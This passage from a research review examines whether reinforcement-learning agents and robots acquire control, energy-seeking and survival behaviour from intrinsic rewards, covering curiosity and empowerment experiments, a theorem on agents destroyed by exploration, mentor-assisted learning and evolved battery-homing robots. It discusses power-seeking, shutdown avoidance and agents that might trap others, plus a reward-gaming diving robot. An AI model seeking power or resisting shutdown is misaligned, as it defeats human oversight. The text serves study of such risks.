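where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. The agent loses reward whenever its picture of the world departs from the picture it has held on average. Rhinehart and colleagues also tried a "certainty" reward, which is higher when the current belief is less uncertain, and a "niche creation" reward, which is high when the agent is certain and its belief also stays the same.

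A simplified case shows how these rewards differ. One particle jumps at random among eight squares, and the agent's model is perfect. The agent can hide, watch the particle from a spot where it sees all eight squares, or stop the particle and stay beside it. In the long run it earns the following number of bits per step:

| Reward | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable views (SMiRL) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
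| Information about where things are | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Certainty | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes stopping the particle the single best choice. For a SMiRL agent, hiding is just as good and saves a journey, which fits what the trained agents did. More surprisingly, hiding is also just as good under IC2, because an agent that never looks has a vague belief that never changes. So the formula alone doesn't explain why the trained IC2 agents went looking for particles. Perhaps, because their models were imperfect, their beliefs about particles they couldn't see kept changing, which IC2 would penalise.

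Rewarding an agent for learning how the world works keeps it from endlessly watching noise. But the agent that watched the particles was rewarded for information about the world's current state, which a random process never stops supplying. In Belikov's example, such an agent gets the same reward, about 2.58 bits, for every throw of a fair die, although it learns nothing new about dice.

The experiment also used curiosity about how the world works. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploration policy to go where the model was still inaccurate, and used that policy's experience to improve the model. Without particles in its model, the agent would have had no reason to stop them.

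### Monsters and a bouncing box

Rhinehart and colleagues repeated the comparison in two 3D worlds seen through a camera. In one, based on the video game Doom, the agent stands in the middle of a round arena and can only turn or shoot while monsters close in. No agent received the game's score. The IC2 agent kept turning in one direction and reliably shot monsters. The information-seeker turned until a nearby monster came into view, then swung the camera back and forth around it. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then alternated between turning left and right so it kept facing the area it had cleared.

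The other world was a large room with a bouncing box, which an agent could freeze or pin against a wall. The IC2 agent usually walked up to the box and froze it. The agent with the combined reward, niche creation plus information, tended to trap the box between itself and the wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement gave the agent extra information. In the simplified case, too, the combined reward is the same for watching and stopping. SMiRL agents tended to avoid the moving objects in all these worlds.

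An IC2 agent gets no direct reward for stopping a particle, so it seems to control the particles as a means to stable, certain beliefs about the world. Nobody ran the direct test, which would be to make tagging change a particle's colour but not its movement and see whether the agents stopped tagging.

The comparison between rewards is more informative about convergence because it changes the goal and keeps the world the same. Some goals led to control, one led to watching and one to hiding. There are too few goals, all concerned with information, to estimate how common control would be among goals in general. Still, the comparison clearly shows that some goals did not lead agents to take control even when they could have.

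Agents rewarded with an estimate of their own empowerment did not take control either. In the two rooms and the box room, they looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random policy. One possible reason is that tagging a particle is permanent. An agent beside a moving particle can stop it or leave it alone. Having that choice adds to the agent's empowerment, and the agent loses the choice once it tags the particle.

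Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with rewards like niche creation would probably learn to trap or disable one another, since other robots are hard to predict. Such a robot might also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless cooperating with them would make the future more predictable. They didn't test this, but the hiders in hide-and-seek did learn to wall in their opponents, though for a different reason.

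### A proof about a universal learner

The claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that curiosity can lead to power-seeking rests on an argument by Hayashi and Takahashi that an ideal learning agent maximises a form of empowerment. The agent is Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. Hayashi and Takahashi have it choose the action a that maximises

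Q(a) − λ ln( π\*(a) / ζ(a) )

where Q(a) is the expected return, π\* is the optimal policy and λ sets the strength of a penalty for any mismatch between π\* and ζ. They present the penalty as an existing part of Self-AIXI, although by their own account the original version has λ = 0, which removes it.

The next step uses a standard way to estimate empowerment. A second model looks at an outcome and guesses which actions produced it. The better its guesses, the closer the estimate comes to the true value:

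estimated empowerment = true value − error of the guesses

Hayashi and Takahashi then substitute π\* for the correct answer and ζ for the guess, so that the error becomes the mismatch in Self-AIXI's penalty. They assume this substitution is valid and don't derive it. The correct answer and the guess both map an outcome to the actions that led to it, whereas a policy maps a situation to an action. The equations they cite in support show only that, given how the probabilities are defined, the most probable action is also the most valuable one.

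The proof in the argument comes from earlier work on Self-AIXI and shows that the agent's expected return approaches the optimum if its prior gives the true environment some probability and its set of policies is rich enough. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that the mismatch between ζ and π\* must vanish. That doesn't follow, because an agent can earn the optimal return while acting differently from π\*. If two doors lead to equally good rooms, ζ can favour the left door while π\* favours the right one.

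Even if the mismatch did vanish, the conclusion about power would not follow, because removing the error brings the estimate up to the true value without raising the true value itself. A robot in a corner may come to estimate its 1.58 bits perfectly and still have no reason to leave. Similarly, if a cupboard pays the highest possible reward for ever but locks behind the agent and leaves it nothing to do, the optimal policy is to go in. A Self-AIXI agent that learned this policy perfectly would have no empowerment, even though it had no mismatch.

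Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their conclusion with an agent that must choose between a region with many possible actions and one with few, when both give the same short-term reward. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions, but a curious agent doesn't necessarily, since rewards for curiosity and empowerment led agents in opposite directions on the lava-and-ice grid. Hayashi and Takahashi's paper contains no experiments, so its case for power-seeking depends entirely on these steps.

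### Staying alive to keep moving

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes a different intrinsic reward, known as maximum path occupancy. The agent tries to spread itself over as many future paths of actions and states as it can. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the value of a state as the expected sum of

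γᵗ [ α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action) ]

over all future steps t. The weight α pays for varied actions and β for unpredictable results. According to Kiefer, the 2022 experiments set β to 0 by default, so the agents earned reward only for varying their actions.

This reward would make the mapping robot recharge. It gets 2.32 bits for each step in which it chooses freely among five actions. With two steps of charge left and γ at 0.9, moving freely for both steps is worth about 4.4 bits. If the robot goes straight to the charger, it gets nothing for those two steps, because the route fixes its actions, but ten steps of free movement afterwards bring the total to about 12.2 bits.

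Charging is a means to an end here, but the agent is rewarded almost directly for surviving. Its reward can never be less than 0 while it lives and is exactly 0 once it is dead. The Breakout bonus for every step alive has the same structure.

Kiefer objects to scoring death as zero, which the experiments do by treating it as a state in which nothing varies again. When a real agent dies, it breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases physical disorder. An agent that wanted only entropy should therefore find death attractive. The agents in the experiments avoid it because their designers have divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, and count only what happens while that division lasts. Kiefer argues that this division is an implicit survival constraint, and that the agents' apparently goal-directed behaviour depends on it.

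The objection is strongest when β is positive, because then the agent earns reward for disorder in the world. With β at 0, a dead robot earns nothing, because it takes no actions and its physical decay isn't rewarded. But someone still had to decide which physical events count as the robot's actions, so Kiefer's point still applies, though less strongly. Such experiments can show that an agent will work to preserve a body whose activity is the only source of reward, but they can show that a wish for variety produces a wish to survive only if the model of death allows some other result.

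### A switch with many settings

For comparison, the 2022 path-occupancy study also tested an empowerment-seeking agent in a grid of four rooms. At each step, the agent calculated the empowerment of every neighbouring square and moved to the highest, choosing at random between ties. An agent following this rule climbs to the nearest peak of empowerment and has no reason to go further.

Belikov argues that empowerment-seeking agents in general may settle on a single controllable toy. When a robot looks one step ahead, a switch with eight settings gives it 3 bits of control, compared with 2.32 bits on an open floor, so it could keep flipping the switch indefinitely. Belikov compares this to people hooked on computer games and doubts that changing the agent can solve the problem, because every reward based on information has some version of it.

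The proposed remedy is to change the environment. In Belikov's design, every action uses energy, and a robot that runs low moves less reliably. Suppose a robot with a low battery hits the setting it wants only half the time and otherwise lands on one of the other seven at random. Its control over the switch falls from 3 bits to about 0.6, which gives it a reason to recharge even though charging brings no direct reward. A fully charged robot would have no such reason, so charging would be a means to control.

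Energy limits may not end the fixation, however. If the charger is beside the switch, the robot can alternate between the two forever. Like a robot in front of a noisy television, it would seek only enough charge to continue. Scarcity would make it search more widely only if the nearby energy ran out or its source moved, as prey does.

Other agents can also spoil a toy by making it unpredictable or competing for it, but Belikov lists ways this can fail. The other agents may be so regular or submissive that they disturb nothing, or each may keep to its own toy. They may even become toys themselves. For example, two agents that always give the same reply to the same signal can each earn 3 bits a turn from eight meaningless signals.

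Belikov proposes to test this in a world of predators and prey, where food raises an agent's energy without adding to its reward. One planned comparison removes the effect of energy on movement. Agents that sought food to keep their control should then lose interest in food. Another comparison replaces elusive prey with food that stays still, because the chase itself might give an agent some other intrinsic reward. Belikov reports no results.

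### Where empowerment and formal power disagree

An agent's fixation on a switch suggests that empowerment can be a poor guide to power in the ordinary sense. Formal power, the average value an agent could obtain over many possible reward functions, often ranks states in the same order as empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove a connection between empowerment and a similar average in worlds with finitely many states. An agent learns a set of skills and then receives a random reward function that favours no state in advance. The return from the best skill for each reward, averaged over such rewards, is at least about half the information (in natural units) that the skills carry about future states. Agents with many different goals therefore have some reason to want an empowered position.

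The result sets a minimum but doesn't rank positions. Ji and colleagues show this with an example, to which we add numbers here. At a reliable fork, a robot chooses one of two rooms and always ends up there for good. At an unreliable fork, it chooses among three rooms, ends up in the chosen one 80 per cent of the time, and lands in each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit at the reliable fork and only 0.66 bits at the unreliable one. But if each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, formal power is 0.667 at the reliable fork and 0.675 at the unreliable one. A robot that doesn't yet know its goal can therefore expect slightly more reward at the unreliable fork, despite having less empowerment there.

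Turner and colleagues give cases where the difference comes from timing. Empowerment needs a fixed horizon, and the result can depend on the horizon you pick. Suppose a robot starts in a lobby with two side rooms and must return to the lobby after each visit to one of them. Its empowerment is 1 bit if the horizon is an odd number of steps and 0 if it is even. Formal power avoids this problem because it adds up rewards over the whole future.

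In another of their cases, an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and finishes in one of two final states, like a robot taking one of two corridors to one of two rooms. In one building each corridor leads to its own room, and in the other both corridors lead to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, since the robot always has two places it could be. Yet a robot rewarded for taking the left corridor and finishing in the right-hand room may be able to do both only in the connected building. With independent random rewards, formal power is higher there. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could be repaired by considering whole trajectories. Counting routes instead of destinations gives 2 bits in the connected building, which has four routes, and 1 bit in the other, which has two.

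That repair doesn't help when the extra options make no difference to anyone. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds an agent can have unlimited empowerment while its skills earn almost identical returns under any smoothly varying reward. For example, a robot arm that could put a cup in any of a million positions, all within a millimetre of one another, would have almost 20 bits of empowerment if its sensors could distinguish them. Someone who wanted the cup could pick it up just as easily from any of those positions.

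## One life without resets

Most of the agents described so far could start over after failing. Breakout restarted after the last life, and a new episode began after every slip into the lava. A robot working alone in a building gets a single run of experience, with no reset after a mistake.

### The assumption of reversibility

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent's world is ergodic, meaning that from any state a suitable policy can eventually reach any other. An agent in such a world can safely learn by trying everything, because it can always get back to where it was and, over a long enough life, make up for what it lost. Resets allow the same kind of learning in worlds where some mistakes can't otherwise be undone. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard training tasks reset the world every 100 to 1,000 steps,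 typically a few seconds to a few minutes of activity.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all learning theory assumes, openly or not, that an agent can recover from any error. Physical robots violate this assumption in ordinary ways, as when an arm pushes a cup out of reach or a legged robot falls and can't stand up. The paper illustrates the theoretical difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by taking one, and it can't undo that choice, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

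A less obvious way to avoid it is to judge the agent only from its current position. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as any policy could from that position. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for testing general-purpose learners, notes the drawback that every policy meets this standard once the agent has fallen into a trap it can't escape, since no other policy would do better there.

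### Why enough exploration ends in destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard is dangerous to pursue. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's value is the discounted average of its future rewards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its value approaches the best value available from its current position. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to close this gap only on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

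The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual world has a value that approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. This assumption is called No Heaven.

The main step is a lemma that such an agent must "try everything", and keep trying it. Suppose the mapping robot regularly passes a stairwell door, has gone through it five times to no benefit, and will never go through it again. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the robot goes through a sixth time, after which every step gives the maximum reward forever. Because the robot never does, everything it sees fits both worlds. In the second world, going through the door again has a value of 1, while the robot's actual behaviour is worth less, as it is in the real world. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second world. This contradicts its guarantee,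 which covers the second world because a program could simulate it. The same argument works for any number of past attempts, so the robot can never permanently stop going through the door.

The robot doesn't have to think the second world is likely. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He doubted it and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something. An asymptotically optimal agent with the same doubts would have to jump to find out.

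From the lemma to the theorem is a short step. Suppose that some plan, started in a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, destroys the robot with a probability of at least ε. By the lemma, the robot carries out the plan again and again. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.01, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. It approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

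The robot can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it run out. So with probability 1, either something destroys the agent or destruction becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, after some point, the agent never again has recurring, recognisable chances to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because chances of destruction may keep arising as long as they become ever rarer.

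As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, "incapacitated" is the wrong word for a chess program that can't destroy itself. It better suits a person or an autopilot, which would lose many other abilities if it lost every means of self-destruction. A robot locked in an empty, padded room is incapacitated in this sense. Less intuitively, so is a robot that has made itself so secure that none of its own actions could destroy it. The theorem allows that kind of success, but it rules out an agent that lives beside a real danger forever and keeps choosing to avoid it.

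This undermines the simple idea that more exploration leads to more self-protection. An agent that explores may well discover that survival is useful, but protecting itself requires leaving some things untried, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do. The average-reward theorem, under which most goals favour avoiding shutdown, applies to agents that already know where their actions lead.

The proof also works for events other than destruction. Such an agent will eventually take the building's spare batteries if it always has the opportunity, and will eventually throw its own batteries away if it can always do that too. Someone who saw it only take the spare batteries might mistake this for resource-seeking.

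No practical robot meets the theorem's condition, because a curiosity reward doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour in every computable world. The theorem also doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. It does apply to three theoretical agents. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly picks a possible world at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if that world were real. BayesExp and Inq explore in bursts, choosing actions as a knowledge-seeking agent would. All three try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

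### A button that may start working

An agent that considers how much reward it would lose by exploring can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other, which we can picture as pressing a button, gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the button never working, 1/4 to its working from the start, 1/12 to its working from the next step, and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

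If the agent never presses the button, its value is 0.5. If it presses once at the start, and carries on pressing only if that works, its value is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so it should explore. Now suppose that it presses at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the button will ever work is down to 1/103, and another press is worth at most

1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

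This is less than 0.5, so the agent never presses again. It would give up much sooner than step 100, since a single failed press at step 8 or later is enough. After a failed press at step t, the chance that the button will ever work is 1/(t + 3), and pressing cannot be worthwhile once that chance is 1/11 or less.

The button in this example is harmless, since a failed press loses the agent only one step's reward. An agent that leaves it alone has found something better to do and isn't necessarily being cautious. If pressing could also destroy the agent, it would have a further reason to stop. AIXI, the theoretical learner from the discussion of curiosity, may likewise stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. An agent that stops pressing may never learn that the button started working at step 200.

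### Letting someone else explore

A long-lived agent in a dangerous world therefore has to limit its exploration, depend on someone to keep its surroundings safe, or let someone else explore for it. Cohen and colleagues compare the second option to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a mistake may cause a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things to avoid.

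Their own agent, Mentee, takes the third option. It estimates how much it would learn, about the world and about its mentor's habits, if the mentor chose its actions for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. As long as its horizon stays bounded, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would.

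Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps, and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed its mentor. It also outperformed Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

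A little supervision was enough here, but Mentee relied on the mentor to know where the traps were. It asked for help because it expected to learn something, not because it had a separate goal of surviving. It is also not guaranteed to be safe when it acts for itself, since it could generalise wrongly and walk into a trap.

Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result about mentors. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but acts separately, so an agent that falls into a trap can't count as optimal. Their algorithm's average shortfall per step approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The agent has to recognise when a situation resembles one it has seen before, and it asks the mentor when the situation is unfamiliar. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), showed that without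 some such condition, an algorithm must in general either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Cutting the average shortfall guaranteed by this bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. A robot with a camera has far more than ten dimensions to deal with, although it may do better in practice than the bound requires.

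An agent without a mentor can also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a cautious algorithm whose average shortfall approaches zero even when a single action can cause arbitrarily large losses. The result assumes that situations come from a fixed distribution, but a robot's actions change which situations it meets next.

### Robots that undo their own work

When engineers train real robots, someone has to keep returning objects to their starting positions between attempts. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), the robot learned a second policy that undid the work of the first, and the method cut an attempt short when it seemed likely to become irreversible. On a pushing task, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. Other researchers chose tasks that undo one another. Telrandhe and Sharma report in *Practice Is Not Free*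 (2026) that one team trained a robot hand this way for over 60 hours without human resets.

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, EARL, to compare such methods on six simulated tasks, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The best reset-free method scored 0.98 out of 1 at moving a mug to a coaster, while an agent with frequent resets scored 0.80. At inserting a peg, the best reset-free method scored 0.02, while an agent with frequent resets scored 1. Without frequent resets, agents drifted into unhelpful states. The gripper moved towards the corners of the table, and the peg got stuck near the goal.

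Learning a task without resets made agents more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug-moving agents from random positions, policies from two reset-free methods lost 2 and 14 per cent of their performance, while the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37 per cent. The reset-free agents had practised in awkward positions, so they could cope with more of them. This gain in ability doesn't show that the agents sought to keep their options open.

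Standard learning algorithms also struggle without resets. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested four of them on five simulated tasks. They made sure recovery was possible, for example by letting an ant-like robot's legs bend far enough to right it after a flip. On three of the tasks, none of the algorithms learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. A humanoid that was supposed to stand up stayed in a small range of poor positions, though it could have escaped. Occasional random resets usually helped, partly by freeing agents from places they couldn't explore their way out of.

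Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found a similar result with a simulated two-joint arm. Without regular resets, the arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its base joint, even though each target it reached would have earned 100 points. Making the arm's actions more random whenever its performance stopped improving was one effective remedy. This works when the worst outcome is a jammed joint, but it would be the wrong response near a stairwell, where a robot could fall.

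### How often people still step in

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let simulated agents request a reset when they estimated that they were stuck. At each reset, a supervisor also labelled some of the visited states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so the algorithm could find that first state with few labels by repeatedly halving the record.

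The newest physical experiments rely on tasks that come in reversible pairs. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm eight tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. After each attempt, a vision-language model assessed the table and chose a task that was now possible, favouring those the robot had recently done badly. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. In one six-hour run, people had to rearrange the objects 30 times: 21 times because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, 7 because it had put objects where it could hardly separate them, and twice because it had moved something out of reach. The robot's longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

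Telrandhe and Sharma built a cheaper arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. Under their simplest rule, it asked for help only when the cube was out of reach. Under a second rule, it also asked after two failures in a row. The second rule doubled interventions per success, from 0.14 to 0.29, but saved no robot time, because an attempt right after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other.

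| Study | Experience | Human interventions | Was the policy learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, moving a mug (simulated) | About 25,000 steps per intervention | 80 | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues, inserting a peg (simulated) | About 25,000 steps per intervention | 124 | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues, running (simulated) | Up to the point where performance levelled off | About 750 | Yes |
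| Fang and colleagues, eight tasks | 456 attempts in 6 hours | 30 | Yes |
| Telrandhe and Sharma, simplest rule | 47 attempts in 31 minutes | 5 | No |
| Telrandhe and Sharma, retry limit | 32 attempts in 20 minutes | 6 | No |

These counts understate how much the robots depend on outside help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) observes that a robot can need fewer manual resets while still relying on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an automated assistant can step in to help a robot arm as it learns, but the reported intervention rate counts only the steps that a human controls.

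### Falling over on purpose

None of these experiments gives good evidence that a robot learned to protect its future options without a reward for doing so. Xie and colleagues' agents did learn to avoid irreversible states, and needed help less often as training went on, but they had a direct incentive. The algorithm valued any action that led to such a state at

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is an extra penalty. This is the value of receiving less than the worst ordinary reward at every step forever. In a maze with trenches, the agent's learned detector even marked harmless areas away from the route to the goal as irreversible. That helped with the task by giving the agent less to explore, but it also led the agent to avoid places it could safely have gone.

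Fang and colleagues' robot had no such penalty. Its reward depended only on whether the current attempt succeeded, so it gave the robot no direct reason to avoid dropping a mug in a way that ruled out later tasks. Fang and colleagues report the total number of interventions in the run, but not whether interventions became rarer as the robot learned. Telrandhe and Sharma propose penalizing the robot for time, movement and calls for help, which would reward self-sufficiency directly.

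Some agents learned to fall when falls were easy to recover from. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward and for each step on which it didn't fall. After a fall, the simulator stood the robot up again and the run continued. The robot could earn the highest average reward by repeatedly diving forward and falling, because diving was faster than hopping. Farrahi and Mahmood stopped this by removing the constant per-step reward and subtracting 500 for each fall.

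Whether an agent should risk falling depends on the size of the penalty for a reset. Suppose that hopping earns a reward of 3 per step, while diving earns 4 but ends in a fall every 50 steps. A penalty of 500 per fall lowers the diver's average reward by 10 per step, so it should hop. A penalty of 10 lowers it by only 0.2, so it should keep diving. Wan and colleagues used a penalty of 10 per reset in their running and hopping tasks. Agents that learned to count the rewards after a reset earned more overall than agents trained in separate episodes, and did so by resetting more often. A higher penalty reduced the number of resets. When agents could choose when to reset, some did no better than random policies did in the versions with automatic resets.

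The diving robot did the opposite of the Breakout player, which stayed alive because what followed dying was dull. Both learned what usually followed a failure, but not to value survival in general.

Any agent that learns only from its own trials also has to fall to find out that a fall is permanent, and by then it can't use the lesson. If someone rescues it, it can use the lesson, but it has learned only how bad it is to fall and be rescued. Setbacks that last for a while and then end are more promising to learn from, as long as the agent can generalise from them to worse ones.

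An experimenter could test this with a robot arm at a table that has an open edge. The arm would earn reward only for finished tasks, with later tasks counting towards its return, and a cube that fell off would stay lost for an hour. If the arm learned to keep the cube away from the edge, the experimenter could put up a fence. An arm that had avoided the edge in order to keep the cube should then stop avoiding it. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated tasks would show whether the same caution appears under different goals.

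## Energy needs in robots and simulated foragers

A robot can learn more easily from a draining battery than from an open table edge. It can read the falling battery level, and recharging undoes the loss, so it can practise recovering many times before a failure becomes permanent. If trial and error ever leads robots to seek a resource without being rewarded for it, that resource will most likely be energy.

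### A black corner under a lamp

Floreano and Mondada (1996) ran the most direct experiment. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, they evolved a controller for Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. They ran every trial on the physical robot, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, and the floor beneath it was black. Whenever the robot crossed the black floor, its battery refilled instantly.

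Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery of their Khepera robot. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and the robot had a sensor for the battery's level. Khepera's real battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, so using it would have made the experiment last about six years instead of ten days. Each individual's life ended when its battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first.

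An "individual" here is a list of 102 numbers, which set the connections and thresholds of a small neural network that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds. Each generation had 100 individuals, which took turns controlling the robot. The better ones left more copies, and the next generation came from mixing pairs of copies and adding small random changes. The score at each step was

V(1 − i)

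where V is the speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. Floreano and Mondada added up the scores over a life and divided by 150. Steps on the black floor earned nothing, and the walls around it would have kept the score there close to 0 anyway.

The formula has no term for charging, but a robot that recharges can keep scoring for longer. A robot could do respectably by spinning in the middle of the arena until its battery died. Suppose it averaged 0.7 per step, about the best that Floreano and Mondada thought feasible. Without charging, it would run for only 50 of the 150 steps and finish with 0.7 × 50/150, or about 0.23. If it lasted all 150 steps, it would finish with nearly 0.7.

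After 240 generations, the best individual crossed the arena at almost full speed and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for roughly five more steps. It stayed at the charger only long enough to turn round. Floreano and Mondada then started it from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black corner, but with 12 per cent left it drove straight there.

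This is strong evidence that the robot charged in order to keep moving. It changed course with its battery level, which it would not have done if it had reached the charger only as a side effect of its route, and it received no bonus for docking. It also did not linger at the charger, as it might have if it had valued charging for its own sake. It showed no sign of hoarding energy, since it ran its battery nearly flat before each visit, although charging earlier would have given it a safety margin.

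The recordings of the network fit this account. One of its five hidden units stayed at a low, steady level until the battery ran low, then became more active until the robot reached the charger. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and heading, and Floreano and Mondada compare the unit to cells in a rat's brain that respond to places. With the lamps off, the robot drove much as usual at first, then circled in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps, probably looking for the light. Floreano and Mondada infer that it began planning its return with about a third of its charge left. "Planning" may be too strong, because the recordings show only what accompanied the return. Cutting all the network's feedback connections left the robot unable to navigate properly, so that test didn't isolate what this unit contributed.

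### What 24,000 lives leave out

Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning on time as sub-goals created by the agent itself. But no individual learned either one, because its connections never changed during its life. Individuals that happened to cross the black corner lived longer, scored higher and left more copies. This selection ran for 240 generations of 100 individuals, or 24,000 lives in total.

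A single learner with the same battery and only one life would face a much harder problem. To survive, it would have to cross the charger by chance within its first 50 steps. It would then have to learn that this crossing had made possible the score it earned after step 50. Selection avoids both difficulties because it compares whole lives and always has other individuals to continue from when one dies.

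The evolved robot's network couldn't change, so the robot would also keep heading for the black corner if someone disconnected the charger. A population can adjust through further evolution. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that robots evolved for the same kind of homing re-adapted very quickly to important changes this way.

Learning can still affect evolution. *Learning and evolution* explains that an individual's genes don't record what it learns, but that an imperfect individual may acquire what it lacks during its life and so survive to reproduce. Elfwing (2007), in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, describes another Khepera experiment in which the genes set the rules by which connections changed during life. The best individuals needed only about ten steps to learn to move forward without hitting the walls. The task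 had no battery, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot could learn to charge in the same way.

Evolved homing was also fragile. When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles later, once the robots could find the charger, worked only slightly better. After almost 1,000 hours, the best individuals could reach it from very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada thought that learning during a robot's lifetime would help.

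### Hunting for battery packs

The Cyber Rodent project, which Doya and Uchibe described in 2005, used real robots that could learn and evolve. Each robot is 22 centimetres long and has a camera, a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs, and an infrared port for exchanging "genes", the settings that shape its behaviour. The aim was to study where rewards and emotions come from by building machines that have to preserve and reproduce themselves, as animals do. According to Elfwing, Doya and Uchibe kept a colony of four robots running for hours.

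In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (Uchibe and Doya, 2008), three robots learned to gather energy, but they were rewarded for doing so. They shared a 6 by 5 metre field with many battery packs and earned rewards for capturing packs, exchanging genes and avoiding collisions. Evolution added intrinsic rewards, such as one for seeing a pack. After about 130 minutes, all three robots were foraging well enough to keep themselves running. Without the constraints that the main rewards imposed, a robot "just wandered in the environment". That comparison removed all three main rewards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward for packs, but it provides no evidence that the robots would have foraged without that reward.

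Selection can reward gathering energy just as directly. In one of Elfwing's studies, a robot's fitness was the number of batteries it captured. When a central program chose parents by that number, the robots captured more batteries but mated less often than when they chose their own mates.

A later study better separates the effects of reward and selection. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated groups of four Cyber Rodents. Each robot learned from scratch how to capture energy sources and how to mate, with a reward of 1 for each success. A small evolved network, shaped by selection alone, decided which of the two to attempt at any moment. There was no fitness score, but a robot's chance of producing offspring at a mating rose with its energy level, and a robot that ran out of energy died.

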